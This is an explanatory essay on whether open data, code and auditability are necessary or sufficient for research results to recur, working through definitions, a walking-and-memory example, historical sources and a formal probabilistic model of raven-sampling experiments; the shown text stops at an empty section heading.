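# Are Openness and Auditability Necessary or Sufficient for Reproducible Research Results?

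## What it means to audit a study and to reproduce its result

Scientists judge published research partly by whether it is reproducible, which in the loosest sense means that other people can get the same result. They can redo the calculations on the original data, or they can run the study again and collect new data. Both kinds of check have drawn a lot of attention since about 2010, partly because so many repeated studies came out differently from the originals. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier projects in these fields, about half of the well-powered repetitions (those with enough data to have a good chance of detecting the original effect) found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

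*Openness and Reproducibility* (Baumgaertner, Devezer and colleagues, 2018) questions whether openness improves research as directly as is commonly thought. The usual argument is that if researchers publish their data, code and detailed methods, others can catch mistakes and results will become more dependable. This raises the questions of whether a study must be open to checking before anyone can reproduce its result, and whether passing a check is a sign that the result will be reproduced.

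### Four checks on one small study

Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether a short walk helps people remember things. She recruits 80 students and randomly assigns 40 to walk for ten minutes while the other 40 sit. Everyone then studies a list of 30 words and writes down as many as they can remember. The walkers remember 14 words on average, and the sitters 12. She types the scores into a spreadsheet, writes a short script to compare the averages, and publishes a gain of two words with a p-value of 0.03, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about 3 percent of the time if walking made no difference.

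In an *audit*, a colleague downloads the spreadsheet, runs the script on it, and should get the same two words and the same 0.03. If the script gives 1.2 words instead, either the paper misreported the result or the file is not the one the psychologist used. Auditors can also read the files, and may find mistakes that rerunning the script would only repeat. For example, if the psychologist typed 41 for a walker who scored 14, the script would run normally and the walkers' average would rise by two-thirds of a word. But anyone who read the column would notice a score of 41 on a 30-word list.

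The colleague can't learn from this whether walking helps memory. The walkers may have come back to a quieter room, or the psychologist may have tried six memory tests and reported the one that worked. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) re-ran analyses from a large sample of papers. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, they list faults of this kind among the reasons why a precisely reported result can still be wrong. They also note that a re-run can fail because the software differs, because the shared file is not quite the one behind the paper, or because the person doing the re-run made a mistake.

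Another colleague uses the same spreadsheet but changes the analysis. He leaves out students who had slept less than five hours, whom the psychologist had included, and adjusts for vocabulary. Both choices are defensible, which makes this a *robustness check*. If the gain drops to half a word, he has learned that the published figure depended on decisions she could reasonably have made differently. Such dependence is common. Aczel and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, had at least five analysts independently reanalyze one claim from each of 100 studies. Only 34 percent of the reanalyses landed within a narrow margin of the original effect, though 74 percent reached the same conclusion. None of this work brings in new students, so if these 80 happened to be unusual, every reanalysis uses the same unusual sample.

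A programmer who distrusts the script can set it aside, write her own code from the paper's description of the method, and run it on the same spreadsheet. This is *reimplementation*, which Miske and colleagues had to do whenever authors had shared data but no code. Suppose the original script sorted the scores but left the group labels in their old order, so that some walkers' scores were counted as sitters'. New code would probably avoid this error, which re-running the script would repeat. If the two programs give different results, she needs the original script to find out whether the mistake is in its code, in hers, or in the paper's description of the method.

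In a *replication experiment*, a different laboratory recruits 80 new students and sends half of them for a walk. Researchers can also replicate a study with existing records that the original authors did not use. No repetition is exact, so someone has to decide what counts as the same study. Tyner and colleagues give the case of a 2009 American study that used President Obama as its political example. Whether a repeat today should use Obama, the current president, or the leader of the participants' country depends on which feature of Obama matters to the claim.

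If the new walkers do better too, the finding has passed a test that nobody could have run on the old spreadsheet. It may still mislead, since a laboratory that copies the quiet room along with everything else will also copy the room's effect. If the new walkers don't do better, chance could be the reason. Even if walking really does add two words, and scores vary as much as they did the first time, a repeat with 80 students would reach the usual significance threshold, a p-value below 0.05, only about six times in ten. That long-run share is the *reproducibility rate* of the result. The rate also depends on what counts as the same result. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria to their own replication experiments and got success rates from 28.6 to 74.8 percent.

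### One word, several meanings

Researchers have never agreed on names for these checks. *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025), a short glossary from the Center for Open Science, an American nonprofit that promotes open research, defines "reproducibility" as running the same analysis on the same data and "replicability" as asking the same question of independent data. Baumgaertner and colleagues use "reproducibility" for the rate at which a result comes back in new experiments, and call the same-data check auditing. The Center described the state of the vocabulary as "kind of a mess" and acknowledged that it had itself led several "reproducibility projects" that collected new data.

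Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, traced the phrase "reproducible research" to a 1992 paper from the group of Jon Claerbout, a Stanford geophysicist who wanted readers to be able to rebuild a paper's figures with a single command. The group worked with seismic recordings and did not mean that readers should run a new experiment. In 2006 the biostatistician Roger Peng and colleagues kept "reproducibility" for this kind of re-run and used "replication" for studies by new investigators with new data. In 2009 Chris Drummond, a machine-learning researcher, swapped the two terms. Barba found little justification for the swap beyond Drummond's remark that it seemed reasonable.

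Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, sided with Drummond on the vocabulary because experimental scientists had used the terms before Claerbout. In analytical chemistry, one student who runs five titrations in quick succession with the same glassware measures "repeatability," while different staff in different laboratories measure "reproducibility." Which camp swapped the terms therefore depends on the field one starts from.

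In 2016, the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, used "replicability" for getting a result with the original authors' materials. According to *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024), it swapped the meanings of "replicability" and "reproducibility" in 2020. Machine-learning researchers draw the line differently. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, group reimplementation and new data under "replicability."

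Official bodies define reproducibility and replicability differently. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes the two terms in basically the same way as the Center for Open Science glossary. In its guidance to federal agencies, the White House science office (OSTP, 2025) instead calls a finding reproducible when researchers confirm it by several different methods, and replicable when the same experiment under the same conditions gives the same result. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, compared more than a dozen definitions and was reminded of the parable of the blind men and the elephant.

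| Usage | Re-running the original analysis on the original data | Getting the result again in a new study |
|---|---|---|
| Claerbout and Peng, as described by Barba | reproducibility | replication |
| Computing association in 2016, as described by Plesser | replicability | reproducibility, with independently built materials |
| National Academies | reproducibility | replicability |
| Center for Open Science | reproducibility | replicability |
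| Baumgaertner and colleagues | auditing | reproducibility |
| OSTP | no separate word | replicability with the same methods, reproducibility with different ones |

A careless definition of reproducibility can settle the main question before anyone looks at evidence. The statistician David Donoho and colleagues, whose 2009 definition Barba quotes, called computational research reproducible when its authors make all the code and data conveniently available. Openness is then necessary for reproducibility simply because the definition requires it. Whether openness is necessary for a result to recur with new students is an empirical question that the definition can't answer.

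From here on, to audit a study means to re-run or inspect its published analysis on the original data to find errors. A study is *auditable* if others can get the data, code and information they need to do that. *Results reproducibility*, a term that Plesser takes from the physician and epidemiologist Steven Goodman and colleagues, is whether and how often a result recurs in replication experiments. "Reproducible" alone also has this meaning, except when the report discusses a source's own usage. The Center for Open Science refined its glossary for SCORE, a large US-funded project that includes the papers by Miske, Aczel and Tyner, so SCORE researchers use "successful reproduction" for what this report calls a passed audit.

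*Openness* can be partial, because researchers can separately share or withhold a study's background, statistical model, procedures, analysis and data. Baumgaertner and colleagues build their formal picture of a study, the "idealized experiment," from much the same parts. The psychologist could publish her word list and instructions while keeping the students' scores private. Another laboratory could then repeat her study, but without the scores, nobody outside her own laboratory could audit it.

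### Necessary, sufficient, or a good sign

A condition is *necessary* for an outcome if the outcome never occurs without it. It is *sufficient* if the outcome always follows. The memory study could end up in any of four positions:

| | The result recurs | The result does not recur |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditable** | The psychologist posts her data and script, and new students also gain about two words. | The script returns exactly the published numbers, but new students gain nothing because the first gap was a fluke. |
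| **Not auditable** | She has lost the spreadsheet, but another laboratory follows her published procedure and its walkers do better too. | She has lost the spreadsheet, and new students gain nothing. |

The lower left cell would be empty if auditability were necessary for a result to recur, and the upper right cell would be empty if it were sufficient. One genuine case in either cell refutes the corresponding claim. Passing an audit is a stricter condition than being auditable, since a study with public data can fail when someone runs the script. A study in the upper right cell has passed its audit, but its result does not recur.

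The weaker claim that auditability is *evidence* of a reproducible result depends on how often results recur in auditable and closed studies. Imagine 100 auditable studies, of which 60 have results that recur, and 100 closed ones, of which 40 do. Auditability is neither necessary nor sufficient here, because the results of 40 closed studies recur and those of 40 auditable studies do not. A reader who knew only that a study was auditable would still be right to trust it more, because its result has a 60 percent chance of recurring, compared with 40 percent for a closed study. These invented figures would not show that sharing data improved the results, since careful researchers might be more likely both to share their data and to run larger studies.

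People who call openness necessary may also mean different things by it. Something is *logically* necessary if its absence would involve a contradiction, and *practically* necessary if people can't realistically do without it. A laboratory that had never heard of the psychologist could happen to send 40 students for a walk and test them on 30 words, so communication is not logically necessary for repeating an experiment. Baumgaertner and colleagues consider a similar case and call such a match improbable but possible. Science can't rely on such coincidences, so in practice the second laboratory needs a description of the procedure. It may also need *tacit knowledge*, meaning know-how that the written record does not convey, such as how to keep the sitters from chatting. Whether it needs the old scores too is a separate question, and a claim about openness in general does not distinguish the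 two.

In this coincidence, the result has recurred but neither laboratory knows it. Baumgaertner and colleagues call such a result reproducible "in principle," and reserve "epistemic" reproducibility for cases where information passes from one experiment to the next, so that the second team can recognize the match. Epistemic reproducibility logically requires some openness, though much less than public data and code, because nobody can say that a result has recurred without knowing what it was.

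Audits also raise the problem of distinguishing results that would hold up from results that people know hold up. Miske and colleagues reproduced the published numbers, exactly or nearly, for almost three-quarters of the papers they could test. They could not test most of the papers in their sample because they lacked the data, and if those papers count as failures, the share drops below a fifth. They suggest that the higher figure may be closer to how often papers report their results accurately, while the lower one reflects how often an outsider could confirm that accuracy.

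## The view that openness is a precondition

Many advocates of open research hold that a study has to be open before anyone can reproduce it. The idea comes from scientific computing, where a published figure can depend on thousands of lines of code that readers never see. Its first proponents wanted people to be able to re-run an analysis on the original data. Later writers often use the same reasoning to make the much stronger claim that openness is also needed to repeat a study with new data.

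### From seismic images to a general rule

In the mid-1980s, researchers in Claerbout's group at Stanford made images of the earth's interior. A few months after finishing a project, they usually couldn't reproduce their computations "without considerable agony," as Schwab, Karrenbach and Claerbout recalled. Claerbout and Karrenbach (1992) described their solution in *Electronic Documents Give Reproducible Research a New Meaning*. They published reports on CD-ROM with buttons in the figure captions, and pressing a button recomputed the figure from its data, parameters and programs. To check a whole report, someone deleted every figure labeled "reproducible," told the computer to rebuild them, and checked whether they reappeared. Claerbout and Karrenbach wrote that a clerk could do this because it took no expertise in the subject.

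Openness is necessary for reproducibility in this sense, because nobody can rebuild a figure from files they don't have. The group labeled work "nonreproducible" if it relied on proprietary software or unusual hardware, whether or not the images were right. Claerbout and Karrenbach said that reproducibility was possible in principle without electronic documents, but their example was a printed textbook that came with a magnetic tape of all the data and scripts, so readers still needed the files.

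Buckheit and Donoho (1995), in *WaveLab and Reproducible Research*, brought the idea to statisticians working on wavelets, which are mathematical tools for analyzing signals and images. They condensed Claerbout's view into a slogan that people still quote: an article about computational science is "merely advertising of the scholarship," and the actual scholarship is the complete software and instructions that generated the figures. Publishing a result without them, they argued, is like announcing a theorem without giving the proof. They also thought that a field hardly qualifies as a science if others can't reproduce its published work. Still, they did not think anyone could require researchers to publish code, and predicted only that those who published it would do better science. By 2009, Donoho, Maleki and Shahram were arguing that open code and data were needed to restore trust in scientific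 computing, calling them "a necessary response" to its credibility crisis.

Roger Peng made a weaker case for openness. Peng (2011), in *Reproducible Research in Computational Science*, called replication with new data the "ultimate standard" for scientific claims and open data and code an "attainable minimum standard" for when replication isn't feasible. Repeating the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, a vast map of the northern sky, would take enormous resources. Long-term studies of pollution and health take years to repeat, and regulators often have to decide sooner. Peng and Hicks (2020), in *Reproducible Research*, describe a team that released an early estimate of how many people had caught COVID-19 in April 2020 without releasing its data or code. Critics spent much of their time guessing what the team had done. Open data and code would have helped them a good deal as a stopgap until new studies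 arrived, but Peng's argument doesn't make openness a condition for running those studies.

Philip Stark, a statistician at Berkeley, gave the precondition a name. According to EASE's *Preproducibility* (2018), a digest for science editors, Stark calls a study "preproducible" if its description is detailed enough for others to undertake it. The description has to cover materials, instruments, procedures, experimental design, raw data and computational tools. Stark states in his title that preproducibility must come before reproducibility. The requirement applies to laboratory work as much as to computing.

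Two National Academies reports also treat openness as a precondition. *Fostering Integrity in Research* (2017) states that researchers must make all details of their computations available "for the findings to be reproducible." The 2019 report calls transparency "a prerequisite for reproducibility," in the same-data sense. Both make exceptions for confidential data.

Recent statements of this view can sound broader than they are. The 2024 survey *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* says reproducibility is "impossible" unless authors share code and data. This is true almost by definition, because the survey follows a definition in which a second group reproduces a computation by using the first group's own files. Sharing is clearly not necessary for replicability, which the survey defines as getting the result with materials that the second group develops completely independently.

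In *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) call the same-data check "a necessary precursor to replicability," a claim that extends to results from new data. They reviewed 101 papers on using machine learning to predict which parts of a program contain bugs, but did not re-run the experiments. They found 427 problems of design and reporting, and only one paper had none. Almost half the papers gave so little information that re-running the work would be difficult. These findings are worrying for the field, but they can't show that the closed studies would fail with new data, because the team did not test that.

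The claim that a result must be reproducible before it can be replicated is presented as if it followed from the definitions of the two terms, but it doesn't. The National Academies' 2019 report describes a counterexample. Some economists work with official databases that keep growing, so the same query returns different records a year later. Another team can no longer rebuild the original dataset, but it can still use the newer records to study the original question.

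### Three premises

None of these works sets out the whole argument for openness as a precondition. A reasonable reconstruction would be:

1. Nobody can repeat a study that its authors have not described.
2. When a repeat gives a different result, nobody can interpret the failure without checking the original.
3. A result that nobody can check earns no trust.

On this view, others can reproduce a study only if it is open. Some advocates mean open in every respect. *On the Lack of Consensus over the Meaning of Openness* quotes Fomel, who wrote in a 2009 article that independent testing and replication require "the complete and open exchange of data, procedures, and materials."

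The first premise is close to a logical truth, at least for people who repeat a study on purpose rather than by chance. But it covers only the procedure. Another laboratory can repeat the memory study without the original scores. Baumgaertner and colleagues make this point formally, and it fits the history that Peng and Hicks describe. Before computers and the internet, scientists could in practice share only the smallest datasets, so anyone who doubted a study had to collect new data and follow the published methods. If replication required the original data, very little replication would have been possible before the 1990s.

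The premise is more convincing when the code *is* the procedure. The National Academies' 2019 report found that an ordinary methods section can't hold enough information for others to reproduce complex computations on large datasets. Buckheit and Donoho tell of an author who forgot which settings had produced the attractive picture in a published paper. Later attempts produced only ugly pictures, so the author kept the description vague and hoped to stumble on the right settings again. Nobody could have tried that method on a new image and known that it was the same method. Another time, one of the two researchers wanted to apply his own year-old technique to a new dataset, but gave up because he couldn't remember how his software worked.

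These stories are probably the best support for the precondition view, because the second is about new data and the first could easily be. They show a practical need for code, settings and documentation. Neither researcher was held back by missing data, and the one who gave up already had the code.

Buckheit and Donoho also give a good argument for the second premise. In their example, a student tells a professor that the professor's idea doesn't work. The idea may be wrong, or the student may have programmed it incorrectly, chosen poor settings, or plotted the wrong thing. Until the professor can see the student's files, the two can talk for days without finding the cause.

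A failed replication is similarly hard to interpret. Suppose a second laboratory repeats the memory study and finds no benefit from walking. The psychologist may have mistyped a score, her first result may have been a fluke, or the second laboratory may have done something differently. A colleague with her spreadsheet could find the typing error or rule it out. The hardest part is telling a fluke from a difference between laboratories, and the spreadsheet would help much less with that because the scores could look the same either way. An audit therefore makes a failed replication easier to interpret but often doesn't fully explain it.

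Researchers can also learn from a failure without an audit. If the second laboratory tests 800 students and finds no gain, it has good evidence about walking and memory even if the first 80 scores are lost. The National Academies' 2017 report sets about the same standard, calling for enough information about methods and tools that others could either succeed or provide "compelling evidence that the work could not be reproduced." If the new walkers do gain two words, there is no failure to interpret, so the second premise can't show that openness is necessary for a successful replication.

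The third premise concerns trust. Stark, in *Science is “show me,” not “trust me”*, reduces open science to showing all your work. *ActivePapers*, an article about a platform for publishing computational research, calls total transparency the most basic requirement for confidence in computed results. Peng and Hicks write that claims from studies nobody can re-run may be true, but that such studies "simply do not provide evidence" for them. This seems too strong. A careful experiment by a good laboratory is some evidence even if the data later disappear, and elsewhere in the article Peng and Hicks say only that the evidence may be weaker. They also mention analyses that use random numbers. If nobody saved the generator's starting value, it may be impossible to reproduce the exact figures, though the evidence can still be sound.

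Trust in the first study can affect whether anyone repeats it, but not whether walking helps students remember words. Nosek, Hardwicke and colleagues (2021), in *Replicability, Robustness, and Reproducibility in Psychological Science*, call the same-data check "a basic foundation of credibility." They think a replication is less certain to be worth the money if the data are missing or the re-run gives different numbers. That is a sensible way to spend a limited budget. But one could also argue that a replication is more worthwhile when a result matters and nobody can check it on the old data, because new data may be the only way to find out whether it is right.

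Researchers can also earn trust without making their data public. In the mid-1990s, two large American studies, the Six Cities study and one by the American Cancer Society, linked air pollution to higher death rates. The Environmental Protection Agency cited both when it revised its limits on fine particles, and critics demanded the data, which contained personal information about the participants. Peng and Hicks recount that the original investigators asked the Health Effects Institute to act as a trusted third party. The institute recruited a team led by University of Ottawa researchers, who got access to the records and repeated the analyses. The Six Cities study had reported a relative risk of death of 1.26, meaning a death rate 26 percent higher where the air was dirtier, and the team got 1.28. The American Cancer Society study had reported 1.17, and the team got 1.18. Some critics remained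 unhappy with the process.

The audit mattered because there were few large studies at the time. More than 25 years later, scores of follow-up studies had mostly reached similar conclusions, and Peng and Hicks judged that both original studies could disappear from the literature with little effect on what scientists know. The National Academies took a similar position in 2019. According to *Report Puts Scientific Replicability and Reproducibility Under the Microscope* (Thomas, 2019), the committee held that confidence in science rests less on verifying individual results than on accumulating evidence across studies.

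### Hardly anyone thinks openness is enough

The strongest advocates of openness usually deny that it guarantees a good result. Peng wrote in 2011 that a successful re-run does not guarantee that the published results are correct or valid. The National Academies' 2019 report gives the same warning, and its 2017 predecessor adds that some results will fail to recur even when nobody has made a mistake. *Learning from reproducing computational results* calls reproducible research an important, even essential, step, but explicitly does not assess whether the articles it examines are scientifically correct.

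Nosek and colleagues point out that a finding can be invalid even if it replicates with new data. They imagine an experiment in which a treatment meant to increase empathy reduces racial bias. The effect might replicate every time, even though the treatment works by changing something other than empathy.

Peng and Hicks use a 2006 cancer study to illustrate that openness does not guarantee correct results. In the study, Anil Potti and colleagues claimed to predict from patterns of gene activity which patients would respond to chemotherapy. The data came from publicly available cell lines. Keith Baggerly, Kevin Coombes and Jing Wang tried to reproduce the findings and could do so only by deliberately putting errors into their own code. Their work took thousands of hours, and the journal retracted the paper only after years of further investigation.

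Peng and Hicks estimate that clearly linked data and code would have saved perhaps a few months of that time, but they doubt that a sharing rule would have prevented the errors. Reporting by *The Cancer Letter* showed that the investigators knew of many of the problems and regarded them as differences of opinion. Authors who don't recognize a mistake will publish it along with everything else. The Potti case is extreme, so it can't show how often open research is wrong, but it does show that a successful re-run doesn't prove a result is sound.

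A few passages come closer to claiming sufficiency. Destefanis and colleagues write that the same-data check promotes confidence that results are "demonstrably correct." Peng suggests that limited exploration of the data and code "may be sufficient to verify the quality of the scientific claims." In context, both are probably generous descriptions of what an audit can do, and Peng withdraws any guarantee on the next page.

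Sharing files does not even ensure that a study will pass an audit. The *American Journal of Political Science* has a university re-run the analysis in every article before publication, which takes about eight hours per article. According to the National Academies' 2019 report, only 8 of the first 116 articles passed on the first attempt. Peng had better results at *Biostatistics*, where none of the authors who had submitted data and code for a re-run had failed by mid-2011. But only five articles had earned the journal's mark for passing. Their authors had all volunteered, and authors who expected to fail were unlikely to do so.

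### Results that depend only on their inputs

Having everything needed for a re-run is enough to make a result recur when the result does not depend on sampling. For example, there are 78,498 prime numbers below one million. A program that counts them has no new data to gather and no chance variation, so anyone with the same code and a working computer will get the same number.

Getting the same answer again doesn't make it correct. If a program that counts the primes below one million mistakenly includes 1, it will return 78,499 every time instead of 78,498. Openness lets readers find the mistake, but only if they check the code. Openness isn't necessary either, because another programmer can count the primes without seeing the first program.

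Proofs are a stronger example. Buckheit and Donoho observed that other mathematicians can reproduce a mathematical result by reading and understanding its proof. In a machine-checked proof, the author writes each step in a formal language, and a small program confirms that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. If the checker is sound, a proof that passes once will pass again, and passing establishes that the theorem is true as stated. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. A valid proof about "primes" would be misleading if the definition included the number 1.

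Most scientific computing is less tidy than this. On a supercomputer, many processors work at once, and small differences in the order they add numbers can change the rounding of the total. The National Academies' 2019 report also mentions cosmic rays striking processors during climate simulations. It concludes that researchers should sometimes accept any answer within a stated range instead of demanding identical digits. Software also ages. One group of researchers tried to build the programs behind 231 computer-systems studies with available materials and succeeded with only 108.

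More importantly, most scientists want to know about something beyond the computation. The psychologist's script is as predictable as the prime counter, but her claim is about students who aren't in the spreadsheet. Claerbout's seismic figures also follow from their data and programs, but rerunning the programs can't show whether the rock underground looks like the picture. Buckheit and Donoho knew that their own field had this limit. They wrote that they had to run experiments because mathematics alone could not fully predict how well an algorithm would work on a particular dataset.

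## The formal argument that auditability is neither necessary nor sufficient

Baumgaertner and colleagues used probability theory to test the view that openness is a precondition for reproducible results. They concluded that a result can recur even if the study can't be audited, and that auditability doesn't guarantee recurrence. They disagreed with the National Academies' 2017 report, which they read as making data sharing a prerequisite for reproducible results. Three of them, Buzbas, Devezer and Baumgaertner (2023), extended the theory in *The logical structure of experiments lays the foundation for a theory of reproducibility*.

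### The parts of an idealized experiment

Suppose every raven in a large population is either black or white, and researchers want to know the share p that is black. An *idealized experiment* is a formal description of such a study in four parts, written (K, M, S, D).

K is the background knowledge that the researchers take for granted before they start. M is the statistical model, which describes how they think chance produces the data. Here they assume that each raven they sample is black with probability p, whatever color the others are. S stands for the methods and D for the data.

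The theory splits each of the last two parts, methods and data, in two. Methods before data collection include the design, the instruments, and the procedures for finding ravens and judging their color. Methods after data collection are the statistical analysis. The structure of the data includes the sample size, the variables and their units, while the data values are the colors the researchers recorded. In the memory study, the word list and instructions are methods before data collection, the script is a method after it, and the students' scores are the data values.

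Background knowledge, K, is the hardest part to specify. Buzbas and colleagues point out that a study of black swans could have the same model, methods and sample size as the raven study and differ only in K. K also includes assumptions so familiar that researchers don't notice making them, so a team can't make its study fully open just by deciding to.

Partly for this reason, Buzbas and colleagues define openness separately for each part. Six parts give 64 possible combinations, from none open to all open, and the combination a second team needs depends on what it wants to do.

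| Part | In the raven study | To audit the study | To repeat it and compare results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | What counts as a raven, and why its color matters | Enough to understand the files | Enough to study the same question, plus the original result |
| Model | Each bird is black with probability p | Needed | Enough to choose a compatible model |
| Methods before data collection | How to find birds and judge their color | Needed to look for mistakes in collection | Enough to build an equivalent procedure |
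| Methods after data collection | Divide black birds by all birds | Needed | Enough to estimate the same quantity |
| Data structure | Ten birds, one color each | Needed | The parts that affect the result |
| Data values | The ten recorded colors | Needed | Not needed if the result is known |

A result, in the 2023 version of the theory, is one answer from a fixed list, such as "reject the hypothesis" or "choose the second of three models." When the answer is a number, researchers can divide the range into intervals and say that a new estimate reproduces the old one if it lands in the same interval. An *exact replication* keeps the model, methods and data structure and draws a new sample. The reproducibility rate, written φ, is then a limit as the number of exact replications, N, grows:

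φ = limit, as N → ∞, of (replications that return the original result) / N

Nobody can run an infinite series of exact replications, but by the law of large numbers, the observed share that return the result converges to φ as the series gets longer. If 6 of the first 20 return it, the estimate of φ is 0.3.

### Ten ravens and two stopping rules

One researcher decides in advance to sample ten ravens, and eight turn out to be black. Another keeps sampling until she has seen two white ravens, which happens to take her ten birds as well. The probability of what each of them saw is:

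Fixed sample of ten: 45 × p⁸ × (1 − p)²

Stop after two white: 9 × p⁸ × (1 − p)²

The number in front counts the possible orders. Two white birds can appear among ten birds in 45 different orders, but in only nine if the last bird has to be white. Maximum likelihood, a standard method of estimation, picks the value of p that makes the observations most probable. The number in front changes the height of the curve but not the position of its peak, so both researchers get 8/10, or 0.8. The first researcher could also have used the method of moments, which sets the expected number of black birds, 10p, equal to the eight observed and also gives 0.8.

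The second researcher has therefore reproduced the first one's estimate with a different model and stopping rule. The procedures can differ even more. Suppose black ravens are rare and turn up at a steady rate. One team counts 12 of them in six hours and estimates two per hour. Another cannot count the ravens but times the waits between them, finds an average of half an hour, and reaches the same rate. Buzbas and colleagues use a case like this to argue that neither the methods before data collection nor the data structure has to match. But the two studies must estimate the same quantity in the same population. A team that samples only from an arbitrary small subset of the ravens can be wrong about p however carefully it counts.

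Two designs can produce the same estimate once and still have different reproducibility rates. Suppose that p is 0.8, so the first result was exactly right. A new sample of ten contains exactly eight black ravens with probability 45 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2², which is about 30 percent. The design that stops after two white birds returns exactly 0.8 only if it ends at the tenth bird, which happens about 6 percent of the time.

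So even if the first researcher publishes everything, a perfect repeat of his study will miss his correct answer about 70 percent of the time. If any estimate from 0.7 to 0.9 counts as a match, the success rate for ten ravens rises from about 30 percent to 77 percent. With 100 ravens, about 10 percent of estimates match exactly and about 99 percent fall between 0.7 and 0.9. The success rate depends heavily on the sample size and on what counts as the same result, but not on whether anyone can look up the colors of the first ten birds.

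A false result can also recur every time. Baumgaertner and colleagues imagine a researcher who estimates the proportion of ravens that are black by ignoring the ravens and always answering one-half. The result is reproduced 100 percent of the time, but it is wrong unless half the ravens are black. No one would do this on purpose, but two laboratories using the same faulty program could similarly confirm each other's wrong number.

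Their example of a true result that doesn't always recur contains a slip. They add 1 to the observed share of black ravens whenever the first raven is black, and state that the estimate then equals 2p. It would actually be about p + 1. If p is 0.8, the estimate would be about 1.8 instead of 1.6, both impossible because a share can't exceed 1. Their point still holds, because the estimate is close to the truth only when the first raven is white, which happens in 20 percent of studies. The ordinary estimate supports the same point without any built-in error, since it equals exactly 0.8 in only 30 percent of repeats.

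### Why the two conclusions follow

Auditability is not necessary for a result to recur. *Statistics in Service of Metascience* (Buzbas and Devezer, 2024) lists what an exact replication must take from the original study: the methods before and after data collection, the model, the data structure, the type of result, and its value. The list does not include the data values, which an audit needs. A team that repeats the first raven study, for example, finds its own birds and never uses the colors of the original ten.

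There is an exception when the original team hasn't reported its result clearly. Suppose a study scores three models. If the original team reports which model won, or just the three scores, another team has all it needs for the comparison. If the original team reports neither, the other team has to redo the analysis on the original data to find out the result. Open data can therefore make up for poor reporting, although a sentence in the paper stating the result would have been enough.

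Auditability is also not sufficient, in the sense that it sets no minimum for φ. The rate depends on how the world produces the data and on the study's model, methods and data structure. Posting the files after the study is finished changes none of these. If the psychologist's walkers did better by luck, sharing her spreadsheet does not change that. In the 2023 paper, Buzbas and colleagues conclude that φ can take any value from 0 to 1, depending on how the study is built, even when the original result is true and nobody has done anything improper.

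### What hidden details do to a replication

Openness also matters to the theory because it affects whether later studies really repeat the original. Buzbas and colleagues describe 24 possible raven studies, which combine six models, two methods of estimation and two sample sizes. If the original team discloses all three choices, another team can copy its study exactly. If it discloses everything except the sample size, and the second team guesses whether it was 30 or 200, the chance of an exact replication is one-half. If it discloses none of the three choices, the chance falls to one in 24.

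Buzbas and colleagues then simulated how such guesses affect the estimated reproducibility rate. Black ravens made up 1 percent of the population, and each study estimated the average number of black ravens in a batch of 1,000 birds, which is ten. Combining two models, two estimation methods and two sample sizes gave eight studies. In each, the original estimate equaled the true value, and a replication succeeded if its estimate fell within a set distance of that value. The researchers ran 1,000 exact replications of each study and repeated the series 100 times.

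One of the eight studies had a reproducibility rate near zero. It used a Bayesian method, which combines the data with a starting assumption called a prior. The prior was centered on one black raven per batch instead of ten, and the study's 30 observations were too few to cancel its effect. By a rough calculation, the typical estimate would have been about 8.7.

If the original team had not disclosed these details, others would have had to make their own choices. Buzbas and colleagues represented this by drawing each replication at random from all eight studies. The estimated rate was about 60 percent, because the rate in a mixed series approaches the average of its studies' rates. In the ten-raven example, if half the replicators sample ten birds and half wait for two white ones, they will match 0.8 exactly about 18 percent of the time, which is not the rate of either design.

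Buzbas and colleagues present the jump from near zero to 60 percent as a case in which the original team hid its method of estimation and its sample size. But the eight studies also use different models, so the replicators must not have known the model either. Buzbas and colleagues also chose the settings to make the effect easy to see, so the size of the jump isn't an estimate for any real field.

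The 60 percent is also not obviously the worse number. The study with the low rate had a badly chosen prior, and the mixed replications found the true value more often because most of them used better methods. Someone who wants to know how many black ravens there are would prefer the mixed set. But when details are hidden, replicators can't learn how often *this* study would return its result, and they may not realize that they have measured something else.

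### Two pairs of laboratories

Baumgaertner and colleagues illustrate the difference between in-principle and epistemic reproducibility with two imaginary pairs of laboratories, which they call collaboratoriums. In both pairs, the first laboratory initially assumes that half of all ravens are black, then sees two black ravens and raises its estimate to 3/4. These numbers fit a standard rule in which the laboratory starts as if it had already seen one black and one white bird, so two more black ones make three out of four.

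In the *closed* collaboratorium, no information passes between the laboratories. The second laboratory also starts at 1/2, happens to choose the same model and methods, sees two black ravens, and ends at 3/4. The result is reproducible only *in principle*, because nobody but an outsider who had watched both laboratories could connect their results.

In the *open* collaboratorium, the second laboratory knows what the first one did and found. It starts at 3/4, sees two black ravens and moves to 5/6, the value a single laboratory would reach after four black ravens in a row. The evidence has accumulated, and the second laboratory knows that it has reproduced the first one's result. This is the *epistemic* kind of reproduction, which logically requires some openness.

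An estimate of 3/4 isn't quite enough for this, however, because the second laboratory also has to know how much evidence the estimate is based on. If the first laboratory had reached 3/4 after hundreds of ravens, two more would hardly have moved it. Yet anyone who knows the estimate, the starting assumption and the sample size can work out that the first laboratory saw two black birds, so in this example the data are effectively public. The same is true of eight black ravens in ten, except that their order can't be recovered. The memory study shows the difference between sharing a result and sharing the data more clearly, because another laboratory can compare its own students with a published gain of two words but can't reconstruct 80 individual scores from it.

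Baumgaertner and colleagues use the two kinds of reproducibility to explain Isaac Newton's dispute with Anthony Lucas, who repeated Newton's experiments on light and got results that contradicted them. Newton replied in 1676 that what mattered was not "the number of experiments, but weight to be regarded." Goethe later objected that no single experiment could prove a theory. In Baumgaertner and colleagues' reading, Newton was already sure that his result was reproducible in principle, so he saw no need for anyone to reproduce it. Scientists who can't be that certain need epistemic reproducibility.

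### How much the argument covers

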